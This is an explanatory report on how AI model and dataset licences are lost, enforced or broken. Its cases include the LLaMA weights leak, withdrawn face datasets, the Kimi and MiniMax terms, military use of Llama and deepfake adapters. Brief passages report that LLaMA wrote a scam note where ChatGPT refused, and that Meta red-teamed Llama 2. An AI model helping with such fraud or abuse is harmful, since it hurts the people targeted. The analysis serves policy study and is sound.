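*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) audited 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application each carried a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). The audit checked each repository for the full licence text and for a notice naming a copyright holder.

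| Work | Number examined | Licence text missing | Text and notice both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 96.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 95.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 8.1% | 74.2% |

Prominent organisations did even worse. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face, only seven (1.5%) had both the text and the notice.

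The researchers think the design of the two websites explains much of the difference. GitHub users usually put the licence in a separate file in a project's top-level folder. On Hugging Face, uploaders typically name the licence in the model card, and the site doesn't require the full text. The search could have missed text in unusual places, but when the researchers scanned 1,089 repositories in full, they found that it had completely missed the licences in only 6.4% of them.

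Notices often disappeared even when the original developer had fully documented the dataset or model. Of 58 links from such datasets to models, 16 (28%) preserved the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 links from such models to applications, 121 (5.75%) preserved the model's notice. The search looked for the original wording, so it would have missed paraphrased notices.

This audit didn't cover RAILs or non-commercial licences, and publishers who use those may be more careful. But the same habit of giving only a licence's name would weaken a flow-down clause that requires distributors to supply a copy of the licence. If the university laboratory uploaded Heron this way, the programmer who made Heron-Desk would have to find the licence text elsewhere before she could pass it on.

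### What a lost label does not prove

Suppose another programmer publishes an appointment-booking program on GitHub under the MIT licence, and the program downloads Heron from the laboratory's Hugging Face page. Her repository contains none of Heron's weights, and the MIT licence applies only to her code. Anyone who installs the program gets Heron from the laboratory, under the laboratory's terms. An audit could still record this as a case where a use ban was lost.

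This is probably common. Wang and colleagues explain that projects typically load a model by giving its name to a standard software library, and the audits identify applications by looking for such commands. The programmer would help her users by mentioning Heron's restrictions, but she has not removed them from the model. If she instead put the weights in her repository under the MIT license, she would be distributing Heron without its terms.

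A change of label between a dataset and a model isn't necessarily a violation either, because the dataset's terms may not legally extend to the weights, especially if the model has memorised none of the data. Jewitt and colleagues say they do not determine whether a particular dataset's licence binds a particular model.

Licence labels also don't show how people use a model. A student who uses a mislabelled non-commercial model for homework still complies with the original limit, and a fraudster can break a use ban without changing the licence file. Public repositories also exclude most commercial products, because their makers keep the code private. The audits therefore cannot measure how often businesses break limits on commercial use, or how often anyone uses a model for a banned purpose.

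Coverage is also limited, because only 7.1% of Hugging Face models name their training datasets, and developers who disclose this may be either more or less careful than the rest. The findings are also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because the paper by Ajibode and colleagues shares two authors with the three audits led by Jewitt. The studies by Laufer and Wang come from separate teams.

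Losing the label that states a restriction matters most for people who would have obeyed it, such as a company lawyer who sees only an MIT license and approves a product built on work licensed only for non-commercial use.

### Automatic licence checks

Software companies already scan their products for conflicting licences, and several researchers want to extend these checks to AI. Jewitt and colleagues' prototype, LicenseRec, compares the licence of a model or application with the licences of everything it depends on. If any of these licences conflict, it looks for licences that satisfy all the upstream terms and suggests the ones developers use most often.

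LicenseRec found at least one suitable licence for 78.0% of the conflicts between datasets and models, and for 86.4% of those between models and applications. These licences were possible corrections to labels, and nobody tested whether developers would adopt them.

Many conflicts over commercial limits can't be resolved by relicensing. Jewitt and colleagues write that it cannot fix a model trained on non-commercial data, so a developer who wants to sell a product has to choose a different model. Permission from the dataset's owner might also solve the problem, but a licence checker can't provide that.

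Some licences are too unusual for a table of fixed rules. Wang and colleagues' tool, LiAgent, uses a language model to read a licence and classify what users can, cannot and must do. On AI-specific licences, it scored up to 89% on a measure that penalises both missed terms and false findings, compared with 81% for the best earlier tool.

The researchers then reported 60 apparent conflicts to the developers of active, popular projects. Developers confirmed 11 and fixed 8 of those, rejected 9, and had not answered the other 40 when the paper appeared. Of the 11 confirmed conflicts, 6 involved RAILs or Llama 2's licence and 3 involved non-commercial terms. The fixes suggest that some developers will correct a mistake once someone points it out. The rejections suggest that a person should review the results before accusing anyone of a violation.

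A better checker would distinguish between fine-tuning a model, distributing it and writing a program that calls it. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (2024) describes MG Analyzer, a tool that represents a machine-learning project as a graph of its steps and checks it for licence problems. It could raise fewer false alarms about cases like the appointment-booking program if developers record the steps accurately.

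Missing information limits all these tools. Ajibode and colleagues found no licence information for 188,976 of the 317,133 language models they studied. They trained a program to predict the missing labels from a model's configuration file and tags, and it was right about 74% of the time. That may be accurate enough to prompt an uploader, but not to establish the terms. The program also learned from uploaders' own labels, so it may reproduce their mistakes.

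People can check licences more carefully by hand, but this takes too long for a site with millions of models. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), annotators looked for licences from a dataset's creators instead of trusting whoever had uploaded a copy, and applied the strictest terms when they found several.

Jewitt and colleagues want Hugging Face and GitHub to show the licences of a work's sources beside its own, and to warn users when the licences conflict. They also recommend generating a machine-readable list of each model's components and their licences, called an AI bill of materials. Standard formats for such lists exist, but no tool fills them in automatically across both websites. A warning on the upload page would probably have helped the programmer who made Heron-Desk if she had forgotten the laboratory's terms, but the website would have had nothing to compare if she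 had left the base-model entry blank to avoid them. The researchers advise owners who need compliance to use contracts or gated access as well as a licence label.

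## Research releases that spread or became products

Audits of public repositories measure how often licence terms disappear, but they show little about how the owner responded or how long a limit lasted. The histories of a few well-known research releases show more about both.

### LLaMA: from approved researchers to anyone

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company chose a non-commercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It also decided case by case whether to give the weights to applicants from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. The ban on business use was a commercial limit, while the vetting was mainly a safety limit, intended to keep the model away from people who might abuse it.

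Meta's restrictions on who could obtain the weights lasted a week. On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that the model was soon available through several torrents, which let people download a file from one another's computers instead of a central server. Analytics India Magazine reports that the leaker had left a personal identifier in the copy, a code for tracing leaks, but that the torrent still worked several days later. Identifying the leaker would have achieved little, because Meta had no contract with the people who downloaded the leaked copy.

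A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought Meta was in the worst possible position, because every malicious actor who looked for the model could now get it, while it remained relatively closed to the general public.

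Researchers at Stanford University were among those who kept to the rules. According to VentureBeat, Meta had given them access. On 13 March, ten days after the leak, they announced a derivative model called Alpaca. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on these examples in three hours, for less than $100. When five of the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, they preferred Alpaca's in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89.

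Alpaca's developers restricted it to academic research because Meta's licence prohibited commercial use and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to build competing models. They also thought their safety measures were too weak for general use. The two companies' commercial limits carried over to a derivative model as intended because its developers chose to respect them.

Stanford held back Alpaca's weights while it consulted Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the leak of LLaMA's weights, called this ironic, since bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. Stanford later published a file in its Stanford Alpaca repository that records the difference between each Alpaca weight and the corresponding LLaMA weight. Anyone who wanted to reconstruct Alpaca from this file also needed LLaMA's weights. In principle this left Meta in control of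 who could use Alpaca, but in practice people could get LLaMA's weights from the torrent.

Others could also rebuild Alpaca, because Stanford had published the training data and the recipe. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that anyone who trained their own version could avoid the content filter and the hidden markers in the public demo's output. The team eventually shut down the demo, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies, but it had no similar way to withdraw the recipe.

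### Meta's takedown notices and the change to Llama 2

Seventeen days after the leak, Meta began asking websites to remove related material. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) concerned llama-dl, a GitHub project that helped people download the weights. The firm that sent the notice for Meta alleged that most or all of the project's forks (copies made by other users) infringed to the same extent, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. One email could remove hundreds of pages from a website that cooperated, but it had no effect on the torrents.

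Meta does not seem to have explained publicly why it stopped pursuing the remaining copies. One likely reason is that many of them had no host to notify. Another is that the notices depended on Meta's doubtful claim to own copyright in the weights. Under the US takedown procedure, if a recipient formally contests a notice, the host can restore the material unless the claimant goes to court. By going to court, Meta would have risked a ruling that it had no copyright to enforce.

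Henderson and Lemley describe another dilemma for companies like Meta, which want courts to enforce their terms against businesses that collect data from their social networks. If an unsympathetic AI company sued over its model's terms and lost, the precedent could make the social networks' terms harder to enforce.

Meta may still be sending legal notices. An undated article by Techyon reports that Heretic, a free-software project, removed derivatives of Llama models from its repositories after a firm representing Meta sent it a legal notice. The evidence is thin, but it would fit the pattern on GitHub, where a notice worked against a publisher that Meta could identify and contact.

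The leak also drew political criticism. On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the model's spread had been predictable. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had sent takedown notices. They also asked both LLaMA and ChatGPT to write a note posing as someone's son who needed money. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote it. If the senators were right that Meta had built few protections into the model, the approval process was its main safety measure.

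About a week later, VentureBeat relayed a report that Meta was preparing a commercial version. On 18 July, less than five months after the original announcement, Meta released Llama 2 free of charge for "research and commercial use", as Confino reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* (2023). The new licence still required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, but according to Fortune (2023), Meta counted users only in June 2023, the calendar month before the release. A company that passed the threshold later would not have needed permission.

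Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described how Meta's approach to releasing models had changed at a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023). Meta had vetted the people who could download the first LLaMA, partly to test what the model could be used for. It could not choose who used Llama 2, so it removed the most toxic material from the training data and had people spend thousands of hours trying to provoke dangerous answers. It also let expert hackers at the DefCon conference attack the model and offered rewards for reporting weaknesses.

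The leak may not have caused this change, because Meta had its own reasons to want other companies to build on its models. The original non-commercial term had also been fairly effective among established businesses. Before Llama 2's release, Zuckerberg said that people had generally respected it and that no reputable company was trying to put LLaMA into a commercial product. The claim is plausible, because Meta could easily have found and sued a company with a well-known product and a legal department. But Zuckerberg had an interest in making it, and Meta could not see what companies did with the model internally. The commercial limit probably kept influencing such companies for months after the leak, whereas the vetting lost most of its value in a week.

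### Face datasets after their owners withdrew them

In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of photographs for training face recognition systems. Its terms allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution. Researchers used DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance recordings from Duke University's campus, to develop software that follows people from one camera to another. Its licence prohibited commercial use. Both datasets were available to download from public websites until April 2019, when their owners took them down after the researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace raised concerns about how the creators had collected the images and what others were doing with them.

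For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan searched for remaining copies and derivatives of the datasets, and read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its known derivatives.

| What the researchers found after the withdrawals | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original | On two public archives | None found |
| Derived datasets containing original images | 5 | 2 |
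| GitHub repositories offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

If the samples were representative, researchers used each dataset or its derivatives several hundred times in the year after its withdrawal. The true number could be higher because the search probably missed some derivatives.

Researchers used DukeMTMC more often than MS-Celeb-1M in 2020, even though the original was no longer available, because they had switched to datasets derived from it. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) describes an earlier count of more than 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, 116 of them through derivatives. One popular derivative contains images of individual people cropped from the original video. Peng and colleagues think its makers could have fully automated its creation, which would have made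 it far cheaper than filming and labelling new footage.

Taking down the websites also removed the official copies of the licences, so someone who found MS-Celeb-1M in an archive could no longer check Microsoft's terms at the source. Neither owner clearly told people to stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed its dataset because "the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but not through the dataset's official channels. Some researchers may have kept using the data because they didn't know why it had been removed.

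The non-commercial restriction was even weaker for models trained on the data. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, one of which was no longer available when they checked. Three of the 21 kept the restriction, and the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. A company could therefore download a working face recognition model without handling Microsoft's photographs or reading its terms.

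To find out whether companies used models trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use in their products, the researchers read 14 online discussions about such models. One participant wrote that nearly everyone assumed the data licences did not cover the models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A representative of PyTorch, an AI software library that includes models trained on ImageNet, said its lawyers thought commercial use might be acceptable but could not give an official answer. ImageNet's terms permit only non-commercial research and education.

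Peng and colleagues call this a potential loophole. A company that trained its own commercial model on ImageNet would fairly clearly break the terms, but it could get much the same result by downloading a model that someone else had trained on ImageNet. They describe their evidence as tentative and anecdotal, and forum comments cannot show how common the practice is. But the later audits of Hugging Face found that most models trained on data labeled non-commercial did not carry that label, which suggests that MS-Celeb-1M was not unusual.

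A ban on commercial use was also a poor way to prevent the harms that critics feared. Peng and colleagues found no clear evidence that anyone had used DukeMTMC commercially, but a government agency could have used it to develop a system for tracking protesters without breaking a non-commercial term. Owners who object to surveillance need to prohibit it by any user, commercial or not.

Research data can come into commercial use without being leaked or withdrawn. Labeled Faces in the Wild, published in 2007, tests whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. At first the available systems performed too poorly to sell. Commercial systems produced only 3 of the 38 results listed on its website before 2014, but 41 of the 49 added after 2016. The creators had issued no licence. In 2019 they added a warning that the test could not show whether a system was suitable for commercial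 use, but companies had already been advertising their scores for years.

### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

The research dataset LAION-5B was used to build a commercial product, Stable Diffusion, in less than five months, apparently without anyone breaking the dataset's licence. LAION, a German non-profit organisation, published the dataset in March 2022. It lists the web addresses of 5.85 billion images with their captions, and anyone could download it. LAION intended it for research and advised against building finished products with it, because researchers were still studying the safety of models trained on such data. But this was only a recommendation, and the list's CC BY 4.0 licence allows commercial use if the user gives credit. The images remained under their owners' copyright.

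Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed Stable Diffusion, using computing power from the London company Stability AI. They trained it on parts of LAION-5B and released the weights in August 2022 under a RAIL that permits commercial use. Stability AI also sold access through its own website.

Stability AI had also supported LAION's work, which led the writer Andy Baio to call the arrangement "data laundering" in an essay that September. On this view, a non-profit and a university collected and used data in ways a company would have found harder to justify, and a company then profited from the result. The opposing argument is that LAION gave the dataset to everyone, including Stability AI's competitors, under a licence that allowed this use.

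LAION's recommendation had no legal force, so ignoring it was not a breach. European copyright law does contain a real limit, because it gives companies less freedom than non-commercial research organisations to copy works for automated analysis. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building LAION-5B. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that LAION could rely on the research exception, even though companies might also use the dataset. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025.

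That case was about LAION's own copying. LAION distributes links, so a company that wants to train on the images has to download them itself and needs its own legal justification for doing so. The charge of laundering is therefore more convincing as a criticism of how the project divided its work than as a description of a legal loophole. People who download only the finished weights don't download the images, so an image's owner may have no claim against them unless the model has memorised the image.

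LAION withdrew its LAION-5B dataset in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found that it contained links to images of child sexual abuse. It published a cleaned version in August 2024. The withdrawal did not change the models that developers had already trained. Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other users soon posted the same weights there.

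### AlphaFold 3 and its substitutes

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, including potential drugs. Google DeepMind described it in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code or the weights. Scientists could use it only through a website that limited daily predictions and prohibited commercial use. More than 1,000 people signed a letter objecting that other researchers could not properly test the published claims. The restrictions largely protected the business of a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, which uses the model to develop drugs.

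In November 2024 Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3 under a non-commercial licence and began giving the weights to academic researchers on request, at its own discretion. The terms prohibit commercial use, sharing the weights, and using the model's predictions to train a similar model. No leak comparable to LLaMA's is publicly known. Drug companies also have good reason to avoid unauthorised copies, since using one could lead to a dispute over a valuable product.

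But competitors could build similar models without AlphaFold 3's weights, because the *Nature* paper explained the method in detail and the main source of training data, a database of known protein structures, is public. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released the weights of a similar model, Chai-1, in September 2024, two months before academics could request AlphaFold 3's. It restricted them to non-commercial use at first but later switched to the Apache 2.0 licence. In November 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 under the permissive MIT licence and reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's. Both groups had trained their own weights, so Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3's weights did not apply to these models.

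A company that could not use AlphaFold 3 had a freely licensed alternative about six months after the *Nature* paper. Some later comparisons found AlphaFold 3 more accurate than the alternatives on certain problems, such as predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. Training the alternatives also required specialists and expensive computing. The restriction still gave Isomorphic Labs a head start, which may be most of what a limit on commercial use needs to achieve.

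The same result would be much worse if the limit were meant for safety. If AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, restricting access to its weights would have helped only until someone published a comparable model. To delay the spread of the capability for longer, Google DeepMind would also have had to withhold the method, and other laboratories might still have worked it out.

### OPT-175B: a gate that held

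Meta had used a similar approval process before LLaMA. In May 2022 it offered OPT-175B, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence, and let anyone download smaller models from the same family. When LLaMA leaked ten months later, Fortune (2023) quoted the magazine Vice as calling it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model. This suggests that OPT-175B had not leaked by then, although Meta had accepted the same kinds of applicants.

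The difference probably came from the models rather than the vetting. At two bytes per weight, OPT-175B takes up about 350 gigabytes, and Meta's own software needed 16 data-centre chips to run it. The smallest LLaMA model takes up about 14 gigabytes at the same precision, and hobbyists soon ran compressed versions on laptops. CyberScoop also reports that LLaMA matched or outperformed much larger models in tests, so people had more reason to want it.

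OPT-175B also had a substitute. From July 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, BigScience's model of almost the same size, so someone with enough hardware had little to gain by leaking Meta's. Nobody has tested these explanations, but they suggest that access restrictions are more likely to hold when few people can run the model, or when they can easily get a similar one elsewhere. Neither condition gives much reassurance about a small, capable and dangerous model.

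### How the choice of cases distorts the picture

People know about LLaMA's approval process largely because it failed. If forty hospitals use a gated medical model within its terms for years, journalists have nothing to report, so famous cases overrepresent failures. Other failures go unnoticed, since a researcher could give OPT-175B to a friend or a company could use AlphaFold 3 in secret. The absence of a public leak is good evidence that strangers cannot easily get the weights, but weaker evidence that every recipient has obeyed the terms.

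The face datasets are unusual for a similar reason. Peng and colleagues chose MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC because they were the most cited withdrawn datasets on a list of 54, and popular datasets attract the most copies and derivatives. Less popular ones can disappear. When the researchers examined how creators stored and documented 38 datasets, they could not find three of the datasets.

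## What happened when commercial terms and use bans were broken

Recent disputes over open-weight models suggest that commercial limits have more practical effect than safety limits. Companies that sell products built on these models have tended to acknowledge the developer or sign a contract, whereas developers have rarely pursued people who used a model for a banned purpose. The comparison is imperfect because none of the commercial cases includes a proven breach. Companies settled most of those cases privately, while people have openly ignored use bans.

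### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026 the company behind Cursor, an AI programming tool, launched a programming model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own work. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users noticed references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. One of its vice-presidents said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

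Under Moonshot AI's terms for Kimi K2, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the model's name. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. If the same clause applied to Composer 2, Cursor should have displayed the name Kimi to users.

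In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated the Cursor team and did not accuse it of anything. It said Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains models for others, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". That partnership may have replaced the public licence's terms. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cursor broke a term when it left out the model's name.

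The case does show how quickly a popular product can attract scrutiny. Many of Cursor's customers are programmers who can examine how it works, and some found the connection within about a day of the launch. But they found it because Cursor had left references to Kimi where users could see them. A more careful company might have avoided notice for much longer.

The remedy was also easy, because a company can correct a missing credit with a sentence. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi in the launch post, and eWeek reports no change to the product's price. Correcting a breach of a non-commercial term would be much more expensive, because the company would have to buy a licence or withdraw the product.

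### MiniMax's ban on commercial use

Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, used a stricter licence for its M2.7 model. The licence (MiniMax, 2026) allows free non-commercial use but forbids commercial use without prior written permission, which businesses request by email. It defines commercial use to include paid products that rely on the model, use of its programming interface to support a business, and commercial deployment of a fine-tuned version.

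The licence expressly permits personal use, including running the model on one's own computer to write code or develop applications. This permission is hard to apply to a freelance programmer who uses M2.7 at home to write software for a paying client, because her use looks like the permitted kind but she is working for money. MiniMax would also have no practical way to discover her use, since she sells the software, not the model.

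The same licence has an appendix of banned uses, including any military purpose, exploiting minors, and spreading false information with intent to cause harm. MiniMax gives businesses an address and a subject line for requesting commercial rights, but the appendix doesn't specify where to report a banned use or what MiniMax will do about one. It does forbid users to let others break the bans.

MiniMax does not seem to have sued anyone over either part of the licence. It later introduced a revenue threshold, which is easier to enforce than a ban on all commercial use because it focuses on companies large enough for MiniMax to notice. Freelancers and small businesses, whom MiniMax could hardly have monitored, no longer need to worry about the ban.

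### Kimi K3 and the cloud companies

Moonshot also moved towards charging large companies when it set a $20 million revenue threshold for hosting businesses in the Kimi K3 licence. The threshold covers all revenue that a company and its affiliates earn over 12 months, so Amazon's grocery sales count towards it. The licence sets higher thresholds for the duty to display the model's name, which applies to products that earn more than $20 million in a single month or have more than 100 million monthly users.

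Interconnected, a blog about technology and China, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. But Moonshot AI defines a hosting business narrowly, as one that gives others meaningful control over the model's inputs, settings or training data. The definition excludes companies that only build K3 into particular features of a finished product and those that only relay requests to another host.

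The clause covers any commercial use by such a company, so a large cloud company could not avoid it by using K3 in a shopping assistant instead of reselling it. But the licence exempts anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's official products or its "certified inference partners". Customers of a certified host also don't have to display the model's name. Customers who have never negotiated with Moonshot therefore have a reason to prefer hosts that have signed, which gives Moonshot some help in enforcing its terms.

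Microsoft's customers could use K3 within days of its release. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported on 30 July that Fireworks was supplying the model through Microsoft's AI platform. If Fireworks is a certified partner, Microsoft did not need to sign an agreement with Moonshot to offer K3 this way.

On 26 August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating directly with Microsoft, Amazon and Google (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, carried in The Jerusalem Post). Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on those companies' clouds. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, had announced one in July without disclosing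 the revenue split.

The parties still disagreed about how to divide the revenue, what data Moonshot would receive and how to audit usage. These details can matter as much as the percentage. *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, considers a business that spends $100 on K3 through Amazon. If the computing cost $60, a 30% share of all revenue would give Moonshot $30, but 30% of what remained after costs would give it $12. Under either method, Moonshot would have to rely on the host's usage count unless it won the right to check it.

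Amazon appears to have been the first to sign a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot. On 21 September, 吕 (2026), in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, reported for the Chinese business news service Yicai that K3 was available on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosted models, and that revenue sharing had begun, with payments based on how much customers use the model. Moonshot had reached a similar agreement with Alibaba's cloud business and was still pursuing others with foreign cloud companies. 钛媒体's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* gave the same account that day. Neither report gives Amazon's percentage, quotes Amazon on the arrangement, or announces a completed deal with Microsoft or Google.

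These contracts give Moonshot income that a licence alone could not guarantee, but they also expose it to American regulators. Interconnected explains that hosts of earlier Kimi models could download the weights and sell access without dealing with Moonshot. It cites Peter Harrell, a former US official, who thinks the government might struggle to prohibit that because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. A revenue-sharing contract is much more clearly a business transaction, which the Commerce Department might block on national security grounds. If the government sanctioned Moonshot, American hosts might have to stop paying it, though they would still have the weights.

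字母榜's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026) reports that on 22 July the US Treasury secretary said he was considering adding Moonshot to a trade blacklist. The same day, another official accused the company, which asks others to respect its own commercial terms, of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable without permission. Anthropic offers Fable only as a hosted service. Moonshot denies the accusation and attributes K3's abilities to its own changes to the model's design.

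### ChatBIT and Llama's military ban

The best-known breach of a safety limit by an identified group involves researchers linked to China's military. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper about ChatBIT, a model designed to gather and process military intelligence and answer questions useful for operational decisions. The paper's six authors came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's main research body. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

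Llama 2's policy prohibits military uses. A Meta policy director told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and contrary to that policy. Meta also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Meta does not seem to have taken legal action, which probably would have failed, because a Chinese court is unlikely to order the country's military researchers to delete a model at an American company's request. Meta also could not cut off the researchers' access, because they already had the weights.

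It is unclear how much damage the breach did. Reuters could not establish how capable ChatBIT was or whether the military had used it, and 100,000 records is a small amount of training data for a language model. But the ban failed regardless of ChatBIT's quality, since Meta would have had no more power over a much better system built by the same researchers.

On 4 November, three days after the report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies and their contractors for national security work, including military contractors such as Lockheed Martin. This was an exception to the ban that Meta had just said China's military was breaking. Meta had the right to grant it as the licensor, but the decision shows that a company can change a safety limit it wrote when its interests change. Unlike the Chinese researchers, American contractors had reason to wait for Meta's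 permission, because they can be sued in US courts and hope to win government work.

### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are fake images or videos that show a real person naked or in sexual situations. Making them without the person's consent conflicts with the licences of the image models people commonly use for this. The original Stable Diffusion licence, for example, forbids using the model to harass others or break the law.

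In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched the public records of Hugging Face and Civitai, a website for sharing image models. They found almost 35,000 downloadable models, most of them on Civitai, that people had adapted to depict particular individuals. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. 96% of the models depicted women, and the people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

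Many of these models are adapters for Stable Diffusion or Flux, another family of open-weight image models. Someone can train an adapter on a good home computer in about 15 minutes, using as few as 20 photographs. The person in the photographs may never find out, and the developer of the original model isn't involved.

The figures do not count proven breaches, because someone could use an adapter of a film star to make non-sexual images, and one person may download the same file several times. But Hawkins and colleagues found that many uploaders used tags or descriptions that signalled an intention to produce sexual images. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examined more than 40 million images and 230,000 models on Civitai and found a disproportionate rise in sexual content, along with many models meant to imitate real people.

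Card payment processors achieved more than the licences had. Under pressure from them, Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would no longer host models of real people. The website needed the processors to collect money from its customers, so it could not easily ignore them. The adapters were harder to suppress. In July the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Anyone who had already downloaded an adapter could keep using it whatever either website did.

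### San Francisco's lawsuit against undressing websites

Some people make sexual deepfakes without downloading a model, by uploading a photograph of a clothed person to a website that returns a fake nude. In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 of the most popular such websites in *People v. Sol Ecom*. His office said that people had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year, and that bad actors had adapted openly released image models to produce pornography.

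The city sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, not under any model's licence. That law lets certain public lawyers sue businesses that break other laws, which in this case included state and federal bans on deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse images. A court can order a business to stop and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. The city did not have to show that the operators had agreed to a contract, that copyright protects weights, or that the original model's developer objected.

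The city had to find the operators. The defendants included companies registered in the United States and Europe, and people the city could not yet name. In June 2025 Chiu announced a settlement with one defendant, Briver LLC, which agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on operating such websites. By then, ten of the websites had gone offline or stopped serving visitors from California.

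This removed services that people with no technical skill could use, which probably prevented more harm than removing the same number of obscure models would have. But it did not recover any weights, and an operator could start again under another name in a country with weaker laws. Since January 2026, another California law has made it easier to pursue companies that knowingly help such websites stay in business, so a lawyer who cannot find an operator may still be able to act against the website's suppliers.

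### The missing lawsuits over use bans

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no lawsuit by a developer over a banned use of downloaded weights, and none seems to have been filed since. Two lawsuits by AI companies are similar, but neither depends on a model licence.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had allegedly used stolen customer credentials to generate harmful images with OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers. In February 2025 it named four of the defendants, who were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company sued under computer misuse law and made several other claims. Microsoft could investigate because the group had to keep connecting to its servers. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, it would not have needed stolen credentials or left records on a company's servers.

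In June 2025, Meta sued a Hong Kong company to stop it from advertising CrushAI, an app that creates fake nudes, on Facebook and Instagram. The company had repeatedly evaded Meta's ad reviews. The claim concerned Meta's advertising service, which Meta controls, and did not involve Llama.

These cases suggest that AI companies are willing to sue over harmful uses that take place on their own systems. A developer that sued over downloaded weights would have to rely on the doubtful legal claims discussed earlier, and would probably spend more than it could recover. It would also draw attention to the harm its model had helped to cause. A commercial licensor has fewer reasons to avoid a lawsuit, but Moonshot and MiniMax have not sued over their terms either.

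### Who complies, and why

Judging by these cases, terms tend to hold against companies that operate in public, have money to lose, answer to customers and want access to the developer's next model. They tend to fail against anonymous people and against foreign users the developer cannot reach.

| Case | Who used the model | How the use became known | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | A prominent software company | Users noticed references to Kimi | Users, then Moonshot | Cursor named the base model, and Moonshot called the use authorised |
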